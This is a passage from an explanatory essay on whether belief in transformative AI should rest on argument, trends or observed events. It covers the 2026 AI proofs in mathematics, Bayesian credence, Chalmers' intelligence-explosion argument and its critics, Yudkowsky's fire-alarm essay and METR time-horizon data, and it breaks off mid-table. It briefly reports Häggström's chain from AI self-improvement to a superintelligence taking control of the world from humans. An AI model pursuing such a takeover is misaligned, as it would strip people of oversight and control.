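# Whether belief in a coming transformative AI should rest on argument, on trends or on observed events

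## What is being asked, and what has happened so far

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People have come to expect it for different reasons. Some accepted the forecast because of arguments, years before AI systems could do much. Some accepted it when they saw how steadily certain measurements were rising. Others accepted it only in 2026, when AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, and many people think even those results leave the matter open. These groups disagree about what it takes to establish such a forecast, which is a separate question from when transformative AI might arrive.

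On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Three people reading the news might react differently. A woman shrugs, because she has expected something of the kind for ten years. Her brother, who has always taken talk of transformative AI for science fiction, tells her that this changes everything. Their neighbour accepts that the proof is correct but thinks it shows little about anything except mathematics.

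None of them has the facts wrong, and the brother's and the neighbour's reactions both appeared in print. The newsletter Understanding AI wrote that the proof might mean AI is close to far surpassing humans, or that the kind of intelligence behind it may not reach much beyond mathematics and coding. In the second case, AI could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Terms and claims

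"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects. "Superintelligence" refers to ability, and means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. "Singularity" refers to pace, and means a period in which AI improves itself or science so fast that ordinary forecasting breaks down. One can occur without another. Hundreds of millions of copies of a merely competent digital worker could transform the world economy even if no single copy was a superintelligence, and a superintelligence that was extremely expensive to run might transform little.

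The idea of a singularity is much older than any system that could bring one about. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of AI forecasts, the Georgetown political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini begin the idea's history with Henry Adams, an American historian who in 1904 derived a general law of accelerating progress from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later expected the curve to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose remark about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history Stanislaw Ulam recorded in 1958. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, published the first claim that a technological singularity was inevitable. He was more certain that it would arrive than of how it would come about.

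People often run together the claims that AI is very capable now, that it will transform the world, and that it may end human control or human life. A theorem bears directly on the first claim, but bears on the other two only through further steps. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is unusually open about these steps in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* He reasons that mathematical ability has much in common with skill at AI research, that AI may therefore be good enough within months to start improving itself, that this could set off an intelligence explosion, and that the outcome could be a superintelligence able to take control of the world from humans. A reader can accept the proof and reject any of these steps.

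An AI that took control away from humans would have transformed the world, so a takeover cannot be more probable than a transformation, though a transformation could leave humans in charge. Fisher and Severini therefore put the question of whether AI will transform society before the question of whether it will help or harm, and complain that the first question keeps being overlooked. Their example is from 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a warning about extinction signed by many prominent researchers. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded as though the experts agreed, but they disagreed about whether AI was on course to be transformative at all.

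### Credence, acceptance and the effect of news

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accepting a claim means treating it as settled in reasoning, planning and public speech. The owner of a lottery ticket with one chance in a million has a credence of 0.999999 that the ticket will lose, but doesn't accept that it will, and so keeps it until the draw. Acting on a claim may require neither acceptance nor a high credence. People insure their houses against fires that they think very unlikely. So somebody can consistently think transformative AI 30% likely, decline to announce that it is coming, and vote for public money to prepare for it. Some disputes over AI forecasts probably arise because people mistake a refusal to accept a claim for a low credence in it.

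Bayes' rule gives the standard account of how news should move a credence, and it is easiest to use with odds. It needs two numbers. The prior is the credence that a person holds before a given piece of evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

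A prior of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. If the news is ten times more probable in a world where transformative AI is coming than in one where it is not, the odds become 10 to 19, and the credence rises to 10/29, or about 34%.

That is roughly the brother's experience, and a jump from 5% to 34% may well feel as if everything has changed. His sister began at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The same ratio of ten raises her odds to 90 to 1, or nearly 99%, so she gains nine points where he gained 29. She can react less than he does and still agree with him about the strength of the evidence.

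The neighbour's case is ambiguous. He may have begun at 0.1% and risen to about 1% on the same news. Or he may have begun at 5%, like the brother, and risen only to about 6%, because he thinks AI would have become good at theorems in either kind of world and so puts the ratio at only 1.2. The two cases look alike from the outside, but the first calls for an argument about his prior and the second for an argument about what AI's success in mathematics shows.

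### The mathematical results of 2026

The Riemann proof came at the end of six months of such news. In May OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an AI-generated disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns the mathematician Paul Erdős's question about how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. According to Understanding AI, this was the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all on problems where the main result had not improved for at least a decade. The debate is mostly about three later events.

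To check such work, mathematicians increasingly rely on Lean, a programming language in which an author spells out a proof so explicitly that a computer can verify each step. Even after a successful check, people still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians set out to prove, and judge whether the result is new and whether it matters.

**Navier–Stokes, 8 September.** The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for some 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) contains a proof that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can break down in this way.

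OpenAI's staff heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. They ran it as groups of cooperating agents and gave different groups different versions of each problem. About 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them that result, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and produced its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

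The agents built on the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked out how to stack infinitely many well-behaved solutions so that the total develops a singularity. They had no way to keep the outside force smooth, as the prize problem requires, and the AI found one. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

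There is also a dispute over credit, which does not affect whether the proof is correct. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced AI-assisted results on closely related problems about twelve hours before OpenAI did. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI had benefited from the work he and Alpöge did with its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

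On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, again from an unreleased model. The Indian Express, in *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that a single agent answering a single prompt, rather than a swarm, produced nearly all the results. The model produced about one family of results for every eleven problems tried. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, cites a count in which the release covered 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics.

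Checking of the October release was much patchier than in September. Techno-Science reported in *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version soon after the release. The title gives 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, after a sign error turned up in a central argument. OpenAI also revised fourteen others and warned that results without a Lean version might contain mistakes. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty of the manuscripts in his own field. He thought seven of them relevant and found only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Anyone who uses the October release as evidence therefore has to say which part of it they mean.

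**The Riemann hypothesis, 20 November.** The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line in the complex plane. If it is true, the count of primes can stray only a little from its expected value. In August an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, and Anthropic said then that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

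The proof took a different route. Alpöge says it began on 6 October with a determinant from OpenAI's release that day, and the work continued until mid-November. He says he chose the approach and steered towards the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he has not mastered a large part of the mathematics. The prose version was more than 250,000 pages long, so he released only the Lean code, which has about 17 million lines.

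No human could read that, but computers could check it. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. They confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis, already in Lean's shared mathematics library, is the right one. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two tools matched the theorem Alpöge had proved to the library's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own tests and, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), found no errors in any of the 175,187 files. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and by the next day it had passed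 as well.

Understanding of the argument lags behind confidence in it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still rests the argument's central inequality on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) explains that the Clay Institute requires proper publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it awards the prize. The wait illustrates the difference between credence and acceptance, because hardly anyone who has followed the checks doubts the theorem.

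### Four views of the same facts

Fisher and Severini divide the debate into two camps. "Transformationalists" hold that continued development of AI will profoundly change society, and "skeptics" doubt that it can or will. Each camp has a strong and a weak form, depending on how much risk of error its members will tolerate. Vinge is a strong transformationalist because he thought the outcome inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak one because he calls it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible.

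Fisher and Severini believe the camps differ more over philosophy and history than over the technology itself. They point to disagreements about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what path technological progress tends to follow. That was a fair description in January 2025, but it fits less well now that some people have changed their minds because of what particular systems did.

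Their camps also sort people by what they conclude, but to ask when a forecast counts as established, it is more useful to sort them by what they regard as enough to justify belief. On one view, sound arguments about what machine intelligence would be able to do justified belief before anything had happened. On another, belief is justified by measured trends, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which have risen regularly enough to extrapolate. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, argued in an essay of September 2026 that one should wait until the evidence is on the front page, and that it now is. The remaining view is the neighbour's, that the events of 2026 are real and impressive but do not establish that AI will transform the world.

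## The view that argument is enough before anything has happened

The first people to accept the forecast of transformative AI did so because of an argument about machines that design machines. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, made the classic version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do better again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

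When Good wrote, no machine came anywhere near this. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. But his argument doesn't depend on the date, so later readers could reject his prediction and keep the argument.

### The argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers rewrote Good's paragraph so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject some particular step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI++ is superintelligence. His argument is then:

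1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to make other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers chose the long timescale to keep the premises modest. He himself put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat above one half, and he would have been surprised to see it by 2040.

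Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by appeal to the brain. He argues that if the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise relies on an extendible method, meaning a way of making intelligence that is itself easy to improve. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, and copying a brain more and more exactly won't make it cleverer. But programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, and Chalmers expects human-level AI to come from such a method or to lead quickly to one.

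Good's intelligence explosion depends on the third premise, which needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. Suppose instead that the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Each machine still designs a better one, but there is no explosion, because the total gain never reaches 22%.

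Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that even among humans, a small difference in design ability, such as the one between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing important. On his view, a 10% gain might therefore well lead to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation.

The argument would work without a single quantity called intelligence if gains in one ability, such as programming, made further gains in it easier and improved other abilities too. If the other abilities didn't improve with it, the explosion would be real but limited to that one ability, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. The neighbour who thinks the Riemann proof shows little about anything except mathematics is raising the same sort of obstacle.

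### Thorstad's objections to the growth premise

David Thorstad, a philosopher who wrote his critique at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that explosive growth would follow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he begins by arguing that sustained accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary thing to expect, so the claim starts with a low prior and needs strong evidence. Growth that looks explosive often levels off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, the population is a little over eight billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off near eleven billion.

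He then gives reasons to expect AI progress to level off as well. Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept doubling in transistor count from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry made up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity with far more labour and money. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Chips face physical limits too, since transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power came with only roughly linear gains in performance.

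Thorstad objects that Chalmers's Turing example is a single data point from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make. The example also conflates design ability with general intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example is weak evidence about intelligence in general.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers offered one defence, answering an earlier critic that speed and numbers could produce much of the gain in ability even if no cleverer kind of mind were possible. A system that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists achieved in years would be far beyond any human, whatever the design of its individual parts. He also conceded that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none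 of the commentators had concentrated on it.

The other answer comes from the theory of economic growth, which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). In a simplified version, let A be the level of technology, and suppose that ideas get harder to find, so that a fixed amount of research effort advances A at a rate proportional to 1/A. With a constant number of human researchers, progress slows down. But if AI systems do the research, their number and speed can rise with A. If total effort rises as A², A advances at a rate proportional to A, which is ordinary exponential growth. If effort rises as A³, the rate is proportional to A², and growth keeps accelerating until something else stops it.

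So falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. Whether one happens depends on whether effort grows faster than the problems get harder, and we can't tell that from the drug and chip figures, which come from research by humans. Thorstad's bottlenecks are harder to answer, because somebody or something still has to build factories and power stations and wait for experiments to finish. He sets the economic claims aside as a separate matter that merits serious consideration. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the working paper, Thorstad (2022), and "undersupported" in the later version. The later word seems right, because his objections leave an intelligence explosion possible but unestablished. They weaken the forecast of transformative AI less, because that forecast doesn't depend on superintelligence.

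### Chains of premises

Doubts about individual premises also compound in a long argument. Someone who gives each of Chalmers's three premises a credence of 80%, assuming that the earlier ones are true, ends up at 51% for the conclusion. Someone who agrees about the first two but gives the third 20% ends up at 13%. Neither is confident enough to accept the conclusion. Readers may also fail to notice a faulty step. The symposium on Chalmers's paper included an argument by the physicist Frank Tipler that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable. It moves from the evaporation of black holes to the eventual collapse of the universe, and then to the need for artificial intelligence to steer that collapse. Chalmers answered that he lacked the expertise to assess the argument but expected most physicists to question several of its steps.

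Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in the other direction, by making a conclusion look too unlikely. A premise that could come true in several independent ways is more probable than any one of them. If brain emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning each had an independent 50% chance of producing human-level AI, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 87.5%. Yudkowsky has named a related error the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people split an outcome into many steps and give each a middling probability without really imagining that the earlier steps have already come true. If AI+ exists, for example, whatever made it possible is also true, and that should raise one's credence in the next step.

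The argument supports only the claim that, at first sight, each premise looks more plausible than its denial. Chalmers claims little more, saying that there is a prima facie case and that people should take the hypothesis very seriously. Treating the forecast as established also requires a reason not to wait for firmer support.

### Yudkowsky on waiting for a sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to warn that advanced AI might be catastrophic, gave such a reason in October 2017 in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. He argued that people who waited for a clear sign before taking AGI seriously would wait until it was too late, because no such sign was coming. He did not try to show that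 AGI was near.

He starts from a social psychology experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They invited male students at Columbia University to an interview. While the students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, the experimenters let smoke in through a small vent in the wall and watched through one-way glass. They ended the session if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of noticing it, by which time it was hard to see across the room.

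Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten reported it. The remaining 24 students sat in eight groups of three, with no assistants, and somebody reported the smoke in only three of the groups. If each group member had reported it independently at the same rate as the lone students, somebody would have done so in about 98% of groups.

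Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm while checking the others, who are also staying calm. A fire alarm breaks this deadlock by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows it. People can then walk out without embarrassment. The alarm does this even though it is weak evidence of a fire. He can't remember one that turned out to mean a fire, and smoke coming from under a door is a far better sign. He thinks much of what passes for uncertainty about AI is the same fear of looking foolish. As a test, he suggests imagining that you put AGI at 50% within some number of years, and that everyone else on Earth did too and thought it proper to act on that. If acting feels much easier in that case, doubt about the date was not what held you back.

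In the original study, however, Latané and Darley interviewed the students who had kept quiet and found that they had mostly decided there was no fire. They had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and a couple thought it was a truth gas. Seeing the others stay calm seems to have changed what they believed as well as what they dared to do. If groups go wrong about AI in the same way, evidence that is harder to interpret as harmless could help, whereas on Yudkowsky's account more evidence would not be enough.

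Yudkowsky argues against waiting for some event to serve as the alarm. AI scientists had said they would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it with their present tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI impressed them as really intelligent. He thinks these things would happen only at the very end or not at all. People are paid to work at the frontier because it is difficult, so their work will always feel difficult. He also thinks people can always interpret an AI's feat as showing that the task was easier than it looked, and he discusses the computer victories at chess and Go in those terms.

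There are two further reasons why specialists may fail to see a breakthrough coming. One is that its timing depends on the best-informed people, and nearly everyone who offers an opinion knows less than they do. When Enrico Fermi's team was assembling the first nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago, physicists outside the secret project had no way to tell that a working reactor was weeks away. The other is that experts judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard it would be with today's tools. Yudkowsky asked how many years pass between the point when the whole field of neural networks can barely do something and the point when one graduate student can do it in a week, and the most common answer was about five. A researcher who says "you don't know how hard this is" may therefore be right about this year, but the difficulty this year is weak evidence of how hard the job will be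 in ten years.

Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and they estimated a 50% chance within about 45 years. Others were asked a nearly identical question, when machines could take over every occupation, and they estimated a 50% chance within about 120 years. Yudkowsky infers that the respondents had no real model behind their answers. That is partly fair, but the second group had first dated the automation of several particular jobs, and a wish to put "all occupations" later than each of those may account for part of the gap.

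### Flight and fission

To show that even insiders misjudge, Yudkowsky names three cases. They hold up to different degrees.

By his own account, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. He told the story against himself at a celebration, in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908. The remark followed a miserable season in which the brothers' glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, found that the published tables were misleading them, and tested some two hundred wing shapes. By the winter of 1902 they were building an engine, and in December 1903 they flew. So the people who knew most about flight were badly wrong two years before it happened, but had a good idea of what was coming a year before.

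Yudkowsky reports that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The figure comes from the memoirs of the physicist Leo Szilard. Early that year Szilard sent Isidor Rabi to ask Fermi about the idea. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if you may die of it. An estimate of 10% is much more open than "impossible" suggests, and Fermi didn't hold it for long. Within weeks he and others had measured the neutrons that uranium gives off when it splits, and he spent the next three years building a reactor, which first ran in December 1942. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying that nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits that he has no reference for it.

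In a lecture that The Times reported on 12 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed as moonshine the hope of getting useful power by bombarding atoms with particles, as his laboratory was doing. Yudkowsky describes him as dismissing energy from atomic fission that year, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford was right about the process his laboratory was using. His mistake, if he made one, was to let listeners think that no other process would turn up.

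Szilard, who drew the opposite conclusion from the same lecture, is probably the best historical example of belief based on argument. He read the report, was annoyed by it, and realised that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He filed for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he had no idea which element would work, and he searched for years without finding one. In late December 1938, when his confidence in the idea was at its lowest, he wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer much point in keeping the patent. His reasoning had been sound for five years, and the evidence for it was arriving in those same days, as Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported the splitting of uranium.

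### What would an approaching breakthrough look like?

The expected wait for an event can stay the same until the event happens. Suppose somebody throws a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is twenty throws at the start, after fifty failures, and just before the throw that ends the game. An observer who says "about twenty more" each time is making no mistake, but the last estimate will be far too high.

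The result is stranger if the observer doesn't know how many sides the die has. If it is equally likely to have 20 or 200, the expected wait at the start is 110 throws. Sixty failures in a row are about sixteen times more probable with the larger die, so after them the observer should give the smaller die a probability of only 6%, and the expected wait rises to about 189 throws. A long run of failures therefore makes it rational to expect a longer wait, and if the die has 20 sides, the observer is most pessimistic just before succeeding. Szilard's letter to the Admiralty fits this pattern.

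Not every technology arrives like a single lucky throw of a die. If success required rolling a one five times, and everybody could keep count, people would see the expected wait fall from a hundred throws at the start to twenty when only the last one was left to roll. Yudkowsky replies that nobody knows how many insights AGI still needs, so after each breakthrough people are in much the same position as before. People who trust trends deny that this holds when progress comes from steadily adding computing power.

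He had also tried to find out what the experts' confidence rested on. At a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered, rather tentatively. One said that a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, if the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, what is too big? Programs were then scoring between 50 and 60%, and this panellist was sure that none would reach 80 or 90% in two years.

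Both were right. A new method had raised the Winograd score to as much as 70% within months, and when Yudkowsky published his essay, with a year still to go, he thought the forecaster should be getting nervous. But the deadline had passed by the time Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI reported a score of 90% in mid-2019. The dishwasher task took much longer. In January 2026 the robotics company Figure showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher.

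Yudkowsky thought the panel's silence mattered more than its answers. He reasoned that anyone who knows what will be impossible after ten years of research should find it easy to list things that will be impossible after two. This doesn't quite follow, because he asked for the *least* impressive impossible feat, which requires knowing exactly where the boundary lies. A running coach can be certain that nobody will finish a marathon in ninety minutes this decade and still be unsure whether the record will fall by thirty seconds. The panel may also have been reluctant to guess in front of Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who might prove them wrong. Still, people who had just spoken confidently about decades found it hard to say anything firm about two years, and one of the two predictions they did make failed within a few months.

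### Hand-picked cases, and Grace's criticism

An obvious objection is that Yudkowsky picked the flight and fission cases because they are surprising. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted controlled fusion energy within two decades, and seventy years later no fusion plant supplies anyone with electricity. Chalmers admits that AI also has a long history of optimism that looked reasonable but led to disappointment, and that this should lower people's confidence. Other projects, such as the Moon landing, were completed roughly when their planners said they would be.

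Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. He grants that people were also saying "decades" when the truth was decades. He claims that the judgement feels the same from the inside in either case and so is poor evidence. In terms of Bayes' rule, this is a claim about a likelihood ratio. Suppose experts call a technology remote in 90% of the cases where it is remote. If they also call it remote in 90% of the cases where it is three years away, their opinion is no evidence. If they do so in only 40% of those cases, the ratio is 2.25, and their opinion should count for something. Wright's remark shows that the rate for near technologies isn't zero. To find out whether it is nearer 90% or 40%, one would have to check a fair sample of technologies, including the dull ones that insiders saw coming, and Yudkowsky didn't do that. His cases refute the view that expert doubt rules out a breakthrough, but they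 can't show that expert doubt is uninformative.

Katja Grace, who led the 2017 survey and runs the research group AI Impacts, disputes the fire alarm analogy itself. Grace (2021) takes Yudkowsky to mean that no development in AI will ever make it common knowledge that alarm about AGI is socially acceptable. Her first objection is that he is wrong about actual fire alarms. People often ignore them, and participants in one experiment kept filling in questionnaires while the alarm rang. She suggests that when alarms do work, they work in several ways at once. They give people an excuse to leave without admitting fear, lend some authority to the idea of leaving, and supply evidence that isn't merely one person's hunch. All of these effects can vary in degree and build up gradually.

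Grace points out that societies came to take the ozone hole, genetic engineering and climate change seriously without any single moment at which worry became respectable. Signals that worry is acceptable can build up for AI as well, through surveys, public statements and respected people willing to speak first. She agrees with Yudkowsky that people tend to be too incautious in groups, but she thinks the lack of one decisive signal matters much less than he does.

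Later events partly support both Grace and Yudkowsky. In 2023, leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction, though no single AI achievement had made it acceptable to do so. Grace expected opinion to change this way, and it fits poorly with Yudkowsky's picture of prestigious laboratory heads still deriding such fears until close to the end. But Yudkowsky also predicted that after any achievement short of AGI, some people would keep finding reasons why it didn't count. As an example, he imagined them objecting that no AI was writing computer science papers. AI systems now write such papers and prove famous theorems, and informed people still disagree about what this means.

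## The view that measured trends are enough

Good and Chalmers ask readers to trust a chain of reasoning, and Yudkowsky warns that no clear sign will confirm it. Many people who couldn't believe in transformative AI on argument alone now expect it, because researchers have begun to measure AI's progress and the numbers keep rising. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, the philosopher Stefan Schubert (2026) defends forming the belief this way. He starts from epistemic conservatism, the policy of believing only what is supported by solid evidence that relies little on theory, and argues that it used to favour the sceptics but now counts against them.

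Until recently, the case for human-level AI within a few decades rested on hunches and long arguments. Schubert thinks a cautious person could reasonably have set the forecast aside ten or even five years ago, because AI had no natural measure of progress comparable to temperature in climate science. Since then, people have found ways to measure AI progress, and the trends are steep. Anyone who still expects transformative AI to be many decades away has to assume that these trends will soon slow. Schubert argues that this assumption needs a theory to support it, so the burden of proof has moved to the sceptic. He accepts that technical obstacles or political intervention could slow AI down, and that some expert surveys point to modest change, but he denies that a slowdown is the conservative assumption.

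Some of these trends need much more theory than others to get from the numbers to a forecast.

### Computing power and the brain

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known early attempt in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Her "biological anchors" method assumes that training a transformative AI might take about as much computation as went into producing human intelligence. A brain may perform something like 10^15 basic operations a second, though estimates differ by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so one anchor is the roughly 10^24 operations a brain performs as a person grows up and learns. A much higher anchor is all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, which Cotra estimated at about 10^41 operations.

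She then used trends in chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate how much computation a large project could afford each year and when that amount would reach each anchor. Weighing the anchors together gave her a median date of about 2052.

Those two anchors are seventeen powers of ten apart. If affordable computation grew tenfold every three years, they would give dates 51 years apart. So the trends were real, but the forecast date depended heavily on which comparison with biology a reader accepted. Schubert calls the report impressive research that still fell short of what an epistemic conservative should ask for.

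### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures what AI systems can do, which requires no comparison with brains. Its time horizon metric is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time.

The method begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and an estimate of how long each takes a human expert. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts, explains that METR's original 2025 study had to combine three sets of tasks because no single test was easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. One set had 66 small pieces of programming work that each take a person one to thirty seconds. Another had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

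METR then runs a model on the tasks, records how often it succeeds, and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. METR found roughly these proportions in spring 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 4 hours at 80%.

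The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's figures for the length of task that AI models can manage. GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra reach about one working week, and that the length doubles about every 3.6 months. In 2025 METR estimated that it had doubled every seven months since 2019.

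If the trend continues from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, reaching a target of one working year would take 5.6 doublings, since a working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long. That would take about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, and more than three years at seven months per doubling.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
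| One working month (160 hours) | 2 | June 2027 | January 2028 |
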